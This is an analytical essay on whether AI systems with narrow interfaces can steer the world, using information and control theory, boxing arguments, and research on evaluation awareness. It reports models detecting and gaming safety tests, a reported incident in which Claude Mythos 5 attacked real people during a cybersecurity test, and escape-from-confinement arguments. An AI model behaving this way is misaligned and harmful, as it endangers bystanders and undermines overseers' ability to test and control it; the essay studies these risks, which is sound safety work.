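# Whether an AI system confined to a narrow interface can affect the physical world

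## The question, and what an interface is

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A program that plays Go receives the positions of the stones and returns the point where its next stone should go. It has no camera, microphone or arm. Such a program seems able to affect only the game, however strong it becomes, because its only output is a move.

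Researchers who worry about advanced AI have argued for more than thirty years over whether this reasoning is sound, and whether it would still hold for a system far more capable than a Go program, or for one that reads and writes text on a screen. If a narrow channel keeps a system harmless whatever its abilities, developers can build very capable systems and limit what goes in and out. If it doesn't, such limits protect people less than they appear to, and someone has to work out how much less.

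### Agents and their interfaces

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A sensor turns events in the world into input, an actuator turns output into events in the world, and the environment is whatever lies beyond them. A person's sensors include eyes, and their actuators include hands. Software receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and it acts by writing to a screen or disk or by sending packets. "Interface" here means the full set of inputs a system receives and outputs it can produce, as its designers specified them.

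Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function a = f(p₁, …, pₜ), where p₁ to pₜ are everything it has perceived so far and a is its next action. Russell and Norvig's toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its sensors detect which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Whatever f is, the sensors cannot detect a third square and none of the actions opens a door. However, designers or a training process may also build facts into f beforehand, and for systems that learn, these facts often matter more than those the sensors provide.

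Calling a Go program an agent in this sense doesn't imply that it has wishes. Russell and Norvig describe the notion as a tool for analysis, and point out that it could be applied to a pocket calculator, though that wouldn't be useful. They also hold that an environment's complexity matters more than whether it is physical, in response to the suspicion that keyboard input and screen output don't make a real environment. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works among physical objects but has only two actions, accept and reject. A program that runs a news website has to deal with readers, advertisers and the internet, even though it never touches a physical object.

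A list of a system's outputs also isn't enough to determine how far their effects reach. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for video games that receives video frames and returns presses of 96 standard keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The model itself writes text in a fixed format, and separate software turns that text into key presses. If the same keys and mouse were connected to an office computer, they would provide most of the input that computer receives from the person who works at it.

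### Three running cases

Case A is a Go program that learns only by playing against copies of itself (self-play) and then stops learning for good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the closest real system, DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its input for Go is a stack of 17 grids. Eight show the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's, and one shows which colour is to move. Its neural network returns 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a number that estimates the result of the game. The program then searches possible continuations before it moves. Illegal moves get a probability of zero, so the program cannot attempt them. In test matches it could also resign instead of choosing a point on the board, and did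 so once its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent.

AlphaZero began with random parameters and played 21 million games of Go against itself in 34 hours. The rules scored each finished game as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and this score served as the reward, the number that training pushes a learning system to make large. Training adjusted the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

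in which z is the actual result, v the network's prediction of it, π the move probabilities that the search arrived at and p those that the network proposed. The last term keeps the parameters small. Every quantity in the expression comes from the board or from the network itself. Apart from the rules, the shape of the grid and a few settings, nothing from outside entered the training.

The designers could have chosen a different interface for the same game. Silver and colleagues encoded chess as 4,672 possible moves, and when they laid out the same moves in a different format, they got almost the same player. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, still describes the Go version the same way, with each move given as the coordinate of a stone.

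Case B is a Go program with the same inputs and outputs as the frozen program, except that it keeps learning from games with people. In self-play the program placed every stone itself, but in case B people place half of them, and their moves depend on their habits, their favourite openings and how well they are playing that day. The program's moves also affect which positions its opponents produce next, and so what it learns from later.

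Case C is a language model asked to play Go. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which Go is one subject among thousands. In use, it receives and returns text. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows a typical arrangement for board games. One message gives the rules, the next shows the board in text characters and lists the legal moves, and the model must end its reply with one of those moves in a box. The box determines which part of the reply counts as the move. Unlike the zeros in AlphaZero's output, it doesn't restrict what else the model can write.

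People may well read that other text. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. Strong amateur players judged its moves accurate in 96.5 per cent of cases and its explanations correct in 55.6 per cent, so a reader who trusts the explanations because the moves are good will often be misled. The model's explanations and move choices are also related. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of LoGos tended to favour moves it labelled as atari (a threat to capture on the next turn), even where the reference evaluation disagreed.

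The form of the input matters a great deal in case C, where the required output is always a single Go move. LoGos reads a game as a list of moves and loses accuracy as the list grows, while KataGo, a specialised Go program that receives the current board directly, does not. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tested how often language models could predict the move a human player of a given rank would make. Models given only text matched the human move 8 to 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 31 to 39 per cent for models that also received KataGo's preferred moves as text, and to 40 to 50 per cent for models that received KataGo's internal activations. The smallest model with the activations was more accurate than the largest one with the written moves.

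### Influence, steering and four questions

A Go program affects the world even if nobody intends it to. An opponent may think for too long and miss a train, and professionals revised their ideas of good play after losing to DeepMind's AlphaGo. In this report, influence means any difference that a system's output makes to the world, intended or not. Steering is influence that reliably moves the world toward an outcome the system selects.

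A rough way to distinguish the effects a program steers toward from its side effects is to imagine replacing it with a device that returns legal moves at random. The opponent would still sit at the board and the computer would still warm the room, so those effects don't depend on what the program computes. The wins would disappear. AlphaZero steers toward winning, and in 100 test games it beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, 60 times. The test is imperfect because an effect can depend on the program's computation without the program having selected it. For example, a beautiful move might start a fashion among human players when a random one would not.

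So there is little to dispute about influence. A system with the narrowest interface has some as soon as one person looks at its output. The contested claim concerns steering, over outcomes beyond the system's task, and it breaks up into four questions:

1. What can the system know about the world beyond its task?
2. What can its output change?
3. Who or what carries the output further?
4. Does the system have any reason to use this?

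A system can influence the world if it has an output and something to carry that output. To steer toward an outcome outside its interface, it also needs information about that outcome and some process that favours the outputs leading there. The frozen Go program seems to lack both, whatever its opponents do with its moves. The language model has plenty of information from the start, but it is unclear whether any process favours those outputs. The Go program that keeps learning from people is harder to classify because it has exactly the same interface as the frozen program but different training.

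### The specification and the machine

So far, this section has described the interface as its designers specified it. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping, from the agent program, a concrete implementation that runs inside a physical system. In its test matches, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips. That machine drew current, gave off heat and took time to choose each move, and none of this appears in the 17 grids or the 362 probabilities.

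*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the distinction with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is made of the same material as her surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels.

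Much of the formal theory describes agents that interact with their environment only through a defined interface. AIXI, an idealised learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, sends out actions and receives percepts. Its environment is a rule that gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. This description cannot include an unplanned channel. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its own policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. The paper also examines a repair in which the agent models its own actions by the same rules as everything else, and proves that the agent's predictions can then fail even in a very simple environment that repeats its last action back to it. The proof needs an adversary to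 pick the actions, and nobody knows whether the predictions would also fail if the agent picked them itself. Changing how the agent normalises its probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments, but the theory of agents without a clean boundary is still some way from finished.

Every real system, including the frozen Go program, is in Emmy's position, but that alone tells us little about whether it can steer the world. Heat from the chips affects their surroundings, but it would be a means of steering only if something in the computation varied it to achieve a goal. AlphaZero's reward depended on who won the game, so training did not reward it for varying the heat.

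### Earlier arguments about confinement

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made an argument against confinement that people still repeat. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of superhuman machines safely. Later proposals for "oracles", systems that only answer questions, resemble Drexler's. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

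At that ratio, a year inside the house takes about 32 seconds outside. The masters can read only a few paragraphs in that time, so the prisoner's advantage is mostly having longer to think about each message, rather than being able to send more of them. But the prisoner is also human, knows there is a world beyond the house, has a fair idea what the masters are like, and wants to leave. Vinge's story gives the prisoner this knowledge and motive from the start, so it tests only the channel and the people at the other end. A language model arguably has the knowledge, but a frozen Go program has neither the knowledge nor the motive, and running it a million times faster would not supply them. Vinge himself doubted that speed helps a limited mind much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

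A later philosophical argument, which involves no prisoner, starts with an AI that people build inside a simulated world whose laws prevent any action there from reaching ours. The system can be useful or interesting to them only if it affects them in some way, and they must at least watch it. Once they watch, information has left the simulation and changed something outside. A perfectly sealed system would therefore be pointless. Information also leaks inward, since a system with access to human writing can model its observers, and even one without that access might infer something from how its designers built its world.

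The argument that such a system influences the world is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that the system can steer that influence. An observer learns something from every move the frozen Go program makes, but that doesn't mean the program chose any of those moves for their effect on the observer. The stronger conclusion often drawn alongside it, that a superintelligence which wanted to get out would get out, requires it to have that want and a good model of people. An imperfect seal may still be useful with early systems, because a narrow channel can give people time to study what they have built before they connect it to anything else.

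In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly once AI systems leave the laboratory, or artificial environments "such as the simulated Go board". In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a reward of +1 for a win specifies the objective completely. Russell's contrast between the board and the world is about objectives, and he does not claim that a system with a board for an interface can affect only the board. A Go program that plays people over the internet has a simulated board and a real opponent. If it keeps learning from those games, as in case B, its reward still completely specifies winning at Go, and a win over a tired or rattled opponent earns the same reward as any other.

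## What a system can learn about the world from a narrow input

A Go program that keeps learning from people would have to recognise tired opponents before it could seek them out. Its 17 input grids show only the stones and whose turn it is, so it could learn about tiredness only from the moves. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets a limit on how much information any system can extract from its inputs, however capable it is.

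### The data-processing inequality

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that knowing one of them tells about the other, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain someone is about X before learning Y, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain they are, on average, after learning it. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be tired or fresh, so H(X) is 1 bit, and a guess based on the opponent's moves is right nine times in ten whether the opponent is tired or fresh. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the guess carries about 0.53 bits of information about the opponent's state.

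Now suppose that something computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

By the data-processing inequality, processing Y cannot increase the information it contains about X. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate, for example, adds information about the plate only if it uses knowledge from elsewhere, such as what digits look like.

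For an AI system, let W stand for the facts about the outside world, A for the system's design, D for its training data, P for its input at run time and M for whatever the system ends up representing. Since M comes from A, D and P,

I(W;M) ≤ I(W; A, D, P) = I(W;A) + I(W;D|A) + I(W;P|A,D)

The three terms on the right are the information about the world contained in the system's design, the information the training data add to that, and the information the run-time input adds to both. A narrow interface at run time makes only the last term small.

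P has to include everything that physically reaches the system. A circuit that picks up stray radio signals, for example, has an input that nobody listed. The inequality also doesn't account for the thinking needed to work out what known facts imply. Good play in Go follows from the rules, so anyone who knew the rules and had unlimited time to think would have no uncertainty about it. AlphaZero could therefore become stronger than any human without new facts from outside. The claim that a system "can only know what we put in" is a good guide to whether it can know what the weather is like, but not to how well it can play Go.

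### What reaches each of the three systems

The frozen Go program (case A) receives almost no information about the world. Its own code and random numbers generate its training games, so the term I(W;D|A) is zero. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaZero's 21 million games contain some 36 billion bits of moves, but none of those bits adds information about the world beyond what is already in the rules and the code. The rules contain a little, for instance that somebody cares about a two-player game on a 19 by 19 grid. A clever reader would learn more from the source code, but the code is never part of the network's input.

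A program can be highly skilled at a task while knowing nothing about the world outside it. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, contrasts AlphaGo, which first learned from a database of human moves, with AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

When the frozen program plays a person, its input carries some information about that person. The oldest of the eight positions it receives holds at most 361 × log₂ 3, or about 572 bits, since each point is empty, black or white. The seven moves since then add about 8.5 bits each, so the whole input holds fewer than 640 bits. Only 33 bits are needed to pick one person out of eight billion, but nothing in the program's training connected patterns of stones with kinds of people. Its estimate of the result will rise when a weak opponent blunders, so its internal state has some mutual information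 with the opponent's strength. But it represents the blunder as a fact about the board, and it keeps nothing once the game is over.

A program that learns from people's games (case B) has a nonzero middle term. The original AlphaGo isn't quite an example, because it stopped learning before its matches, but its training shows the amounts involved. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, its first network trained on 30 million positions from 160,000 real games, each position paired with the move the player chose. At 8.5 bits a move, those choices contain at most about 32 megabytes of information, and much less in practice because many moves are easy to predict.

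Chess moves can identify the people who made them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to recognise players by their moves. Given 100 games by one player, it picked that player out from thousands of candidates with 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers trained it for this task on games labelled by player, which nobody does for a Go program meant only to win. Still, the result shows that a record of moves contains far more information about the players than how well they play.

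The language model (case C) has nearly all its knowledge before anyone shows it a board. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore hold about 250 billion bits, some 400 million times as many as the Go program's input. Much of what it stores concerns people, computers, companies and Go as a human pastime. Restricting its run-time input to a diagram of stones removes none of this. The restriction does limit what the model can know about its present circumstances, such as today's date, whether its input comes from a keyboard, or who is typing, because its training data are older than the conversation.

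### Three frames of a falling apple

A superhuman reasoner might learn much more from a small input than we would. *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the best-known case for this. It is set on an Earth where potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as on ours, and where the stars begin to flicker at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of 512 by 256 cells. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and by then physicists have worked out much of the physics of a universe with five spatial dimensions. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam, if it updated its beliefs perfectly, would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still think Newtonian mechanics more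 likely. It might even guess the theory from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

*[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a forum post that reintroduced the story to later readers, gives a more modest version of it, in which a huge team of people could infer principles like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a system can learn from its input. Each bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. He argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve, and that people who hear the word "bounded" wrongly imagine a limit of familiar size.

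titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that many different laws fit the same few frames. The reply grants that the first frames are worth a great deal. One frame rules out most conceivable worlds. A second, in which the apple has turned slightly, may show that it is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third can show that its speed is changing. After that the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds next to nothing to the first 2,000.

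An apple that accelerates steadily downwards is equally consistent with masses that attract each other, a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or an unseen property like electric charge that draws objects to the ground. A video of two falling apples even looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravitation, because they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure such a force between objects on Earth.

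A webcam is even less able to detect the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian gravity predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate), and light that grazes the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can separate at most 2ⁿ hypotheses, and singling out one hypothesis in a thousand takes about 10 bits. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits. A computer program that simulates general relativity could be short, perhaps thousands of bits long. Yudkowsky is right as far as the count goes, because one frame has more than enough bits to single out a law of that length.

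But bits only separate hypotheses that disagree about them. If G is general relativity and N is Newtonian gravity, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(frames | G) / P(frames | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)]

For an apple near the ground, Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, while each pixel covers about a millimetre. The first factor on the right is therefore effectively 1, and even a million frames would leave the odds unchanged. If a system is considering general relativity after the third frame, it must have been considering it before it saw any. Yudkowsky's example illustrates what a powerful mind could bring to the data much better than what it could learn from them. He points out that Riemann invented the necessary geometry before Einstein had a use for it.

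Testing even Galileo's law takes more than three frames. Any three heights at equally spaced moments fit some constant acceleration exactly, so three frames give a value for the acceleration, but a fourth is needed to test whether it is constant. A hypothesis that predicts pixels must also describe the camera, the lighting and the apple, which probably takes far more bits than describing the law of motion. The pictures in the story also have diminishing returns, since the fourth adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

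titotal also reads the passage as a claim that the theory would become fairly probable, which is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. On the weaker reading the two positions are mostly compatible. I think the physicist nonetheless has the better of the part that matters for interfaces, which is whether more intelligence can substitute for a missing observation. Where the hypotheses agree about everything the system sees, it can't.

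Self-play gives the frozen Go program no evidence about which universe it is in, because Go has the same rules in a universe with different gravity. Whether an idealised reasoner such as AIXI, set to play chess, would have any use for theories about a world behind the board is a question about its motives. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for the other two systems, because their data contain traces of people.

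### Networks that saw only moves

Experiments on small networks show which of these traces networks learn from training. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, a network of the kind used for language models, on Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs on an 8-by-8 board. The network learned to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far, without ever seeing a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

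The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a given square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent when the network had random parameters. Since a probe can find information that the network never uses, the researchers also altered the internal activity to match a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions mostly switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

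This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the position follows from the moves and the rules, and 20 million games are ample evidence about the rules. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A much simpler probe could read the board when it was described this way.

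Chess-GPT is closer to the Go program that learns from people, because its data came from human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained this 50-million-parameter network to predict game records from the website Lichess, one character at a time. Simple probes of the network's internal activity recovered the contents of more than 99 per cent of squares. They also distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 about 90 per cent of the time, although the game records contained no ratings. When Karvonen shifted the internal activity in the direction associated with high skill, the network's win rate rose by up to 2.6 times.

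An estimate of skill was useful to the network because weak and strong players make different moves in the same position. Such an estimate might also be useful to a Go program that keeps learning from people. The term (z − v)² in AlphaZero's training penalises bad forecasts of the result, and against people the result depends partly on who is playing. An estimate of tiredness could be useful for the same reason, if tired people play recognisably differently. In pure self-play, there is no human opponent whose skill or tiredness could be estimated.

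Later work found that a network can predict well without a full model of the world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to predict simulated planetary orbits well. The researchers then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. Those forces did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems. The researchers' Othello networks tended to treat different boards as alike when the same next moves were legal. So a real network given far more than three frames of motion can learn to predict the motion without learning the law behind it, at least when it is trained only to predict.

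### Inferring who is writing

A language model's training text includes many examples of how a writer's age, country or job shows in their words. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer the users' attributes, such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time.

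By 2026, models could use a person's attributes to identify them. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles of the same people. With 90 per cent of proposed matches correct, their methods found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best method without a language model.

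These results depend on how much the person has written, and the matching also needs a set of profiles to compare against. A single request for a Go move, with a diagram and no other text, gives a model much less information. The language and the way the user writes coordinates may suggest where they learned the game, and a question about the move may show roughly how strong they are. If the user stays to chat, the input soon stops being meaningfully narrow.

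### Inferring that it is a test

Models can also infer something about their situation. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.83 probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

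*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The finding came from a lab called Neo Research, which also saw the ability in Kimi K2.6, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

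The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release. It published its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

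Anthropic's own figures are lower, but they measure other things. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity connected the idea of a test with a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, according to a post by cheema. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic did not report in which direction, or how much, this awareness changed those choices.

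None of these percentages measures how well a model can tell a test from real use. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 per cent, but its suspicion would provide no information about whether it was being tested. Interpreting the 96 per cent requires knowing how often the same model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore looked at both the propensity and the ability of four models to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

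A security incident in July 2026 shows that such an inference can go badly wrong. During one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. Its training had taught it a lot about tests and simulations, but it still drew the wrong conclusion about the people it targeted. A system can still make wrong assumptions, because the inequality limits only what it can correctly infer. A mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

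A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially. True and false descriptions of the objective shifted the rate in opposite directions.

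## How much a narrow output can steer

However much a system infers about its situation, it can use that knowledge only through its outputs. Information theory limits outputs in much the same way as inputs, and the relevant quantity is channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry per use. If a sender puts X into a channel and a receiver gets Y out of it,

C = max I(X;Y)

where the maximum runs over every possible distribution of X. The mutual information depends on how a particular sender behaves, while the capacity depends only on the channel.

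### The capacity of a Go board

One free choice among 361 points carries at most log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits, and the option of passing adds less than a hundredth of a bit. The number of legal moves falls as stones fill the board. If a program has about 250 legal moves a turn and takes 75 turns, its side of the game carries at most

75 × log₂ 250 ≈ 600 bits

Scientific American gives 10³⁶⁰ as a measure of Go's complexity, which is about the number of possible games if the players choose among 250 moves 150 times. That is about 1,196 bits for the two players together and 598 for one. One player's moves therefore fit in about 75 bytes, or about one line of typed text.

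Only a program that picked its moves without regard to winning could use all of this capacity. If a program had an average of two equally good moves each turn, it could pick either without playing worse, and these choices would add up to 75 bits over the game. A program that always plays the move it rates highest, and always rates moves the same way, has no free choices, so anyone with a copy of it could work out its moves from the opponent's.

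Capacity also depends on who receives the output. The opponent sees every stone, but someone who hears only which side won learns at most one bit. A language model that plays Go (case C) writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each carries up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer could hold about a kilobyte, as much as 14 games of Go. If software discards everything except the move in the box, at most 8.5 bits get through.

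### What looking adds to acting

Capacity measures how many outputs a receiver can tell apart, regardless of their effects. Control theory, the study of how to bring systems into a desired state and keep them there, connects outputs with their effects. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) measures control by entropy. If X is a system's state before an action and X′ its state afterwards, the action reduces the entropy by H(X) − H(X′). A large reduction means the system reliably ends up in one of a few states. Control requires this, but those states must also be the desired ones.

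In open-loop control, the controller acts without looking, like a hand brake. In closed-loop control, it measures the system and chooses its action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C)

where C is the controller's state, which determines its action. The first term on the right is the largest entropy reduction that any one action can achieve without measurement, from any starting distribution. Measurement can add at most I(X;C), the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the system.

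The smallest example is a single bit, such as a light that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Open-loop control, which acts without sensing the light, leaves its state as uncertain as before. A controller that sees the light can always turn it off, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller gets only about 0.53 bits of information, and the light ends up off nine times in ten.

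I(X;C) also cannot exceed the number of bits in the choice of action. Even if a Go program knew everything about its opponent's life, that knowledge could add at most 8.5 bits per move to the right-hand side. The frozen Go program (case A) affects things off the board only in the way a controller affects the light by flipping it without looking.

The open-loop term can still be large. A switch that always turns the light off removes a whole bit of uncertainty about the light's state without any measurement, because the switch's design fixes the outcome. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies the theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow, leaves this term out of its summary of the result. Without the term, the inequality would be false for devices such as a hand brake, which stops a car without measuring its speed.

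The phrase "from any starting distribution" matters too. Suppose a safe with a four-digit code contains 1,000 switches in unknown positions. A visitor may enter one code and, if the safe opens, set all the switches. The code amounts to 13.3 bits. A visitor who guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe, and so removes an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the switches, whereas a visitor who knows the code removes 1,000 bits. The inequality still holds because its first term covers every starting distribution, including one in which the guessed code is correct, but where there are locks, 13 bits of knowledge can give far more than 13 bits of control.

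### Holding an unstable system steady

Many systems need correcting over and over. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asked what the lowest rate is, in bits per unit time, at which feedback can stabilise a given system. Earlier work had answered this for linear systems, of which the simplest is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the distance from the target, u is the correction, and a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows at each step. By the data-rate theorem, if |a| is greater than 1, the controller needs more than log₂|a| bits per step to keep x within limits. If a system is unstable in several directions at once, the required rate is the sum of the logarithms for all of them. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003) credit this result to Nair and Evans in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*.

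*Control Capacity* (2017) explains the theorem in terms of binary digits. Multiplying x by 8 moves its binary digits up by three places, so at every step three digits that were too small to matter become large enough to matter. The controller has to cancel these digits, and it needs their values to do so.

The required rate can be very low. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the minimum number of possible messages per step is *a* rounded down, plus one. When *a* is at least 1 but less than 2, two possible messages are enough, or one bit per step.

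Suppose a = 1.5, each random disturbance is between −1 and 1, and x starts somewhere between −4 and 4. Without a correction, growth would put the next x between −6 and 6, even before the disturbance. The one bit gives the sign of x, and the controller subtracts 3 if x is positive or adds 3 if it is negative. This leaves x between −3 and 3. The disturbance widens the range to between −4 and 4 again, and the cycle can repeat forever. When the disturbances have no fixed limit, Kostina and colleagues occasionally use the bit to check whether x has left its expected range. If it has, the controller widens the range until it contains x again.

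In this arrangement, the part that sees the whole state can send only yes-or-no messages, and the part that acts sees only those messages. An AI system that knew everything but had a one-bit output could be the sender. The receiver has to remember earlier messages and follow an agreed rule for turning them into corrections, so somebody has to build it for that purpose.

By the same count, a choice of 361 messages at each step is enough to hold a process steady if its growth factor per step is below 361. The time between steps also matters. A process that doubles every second grows by a factor of 2³⁰ in thirty seconds, so a program that moved once every thirty seconds would need more than 30 bits per move to hold it steady, but a Go move carries only about 8.5 bits.

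### Empowerment

These results describe control from the viewpoint of someone who can see the controlled system. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure that depends only on the agent's own inputs and outputs. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

E = max I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where Aₜⁿ is the sequence of n actions that starts at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and the maximum runs over all distributions of the actions. An agent with a hundred different actions has zero empowerment if they all lead to the same reading.

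Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculate empowerment for an agent on an endless grid. The agent senses its own position and can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. It can reach 5 cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Over five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.9 bits. They then add a box that the agent can push. If the agent can sense where the box is, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.8 bits in cells near the box. If it can't, its empowerment stays at 5.9 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box in the same way.

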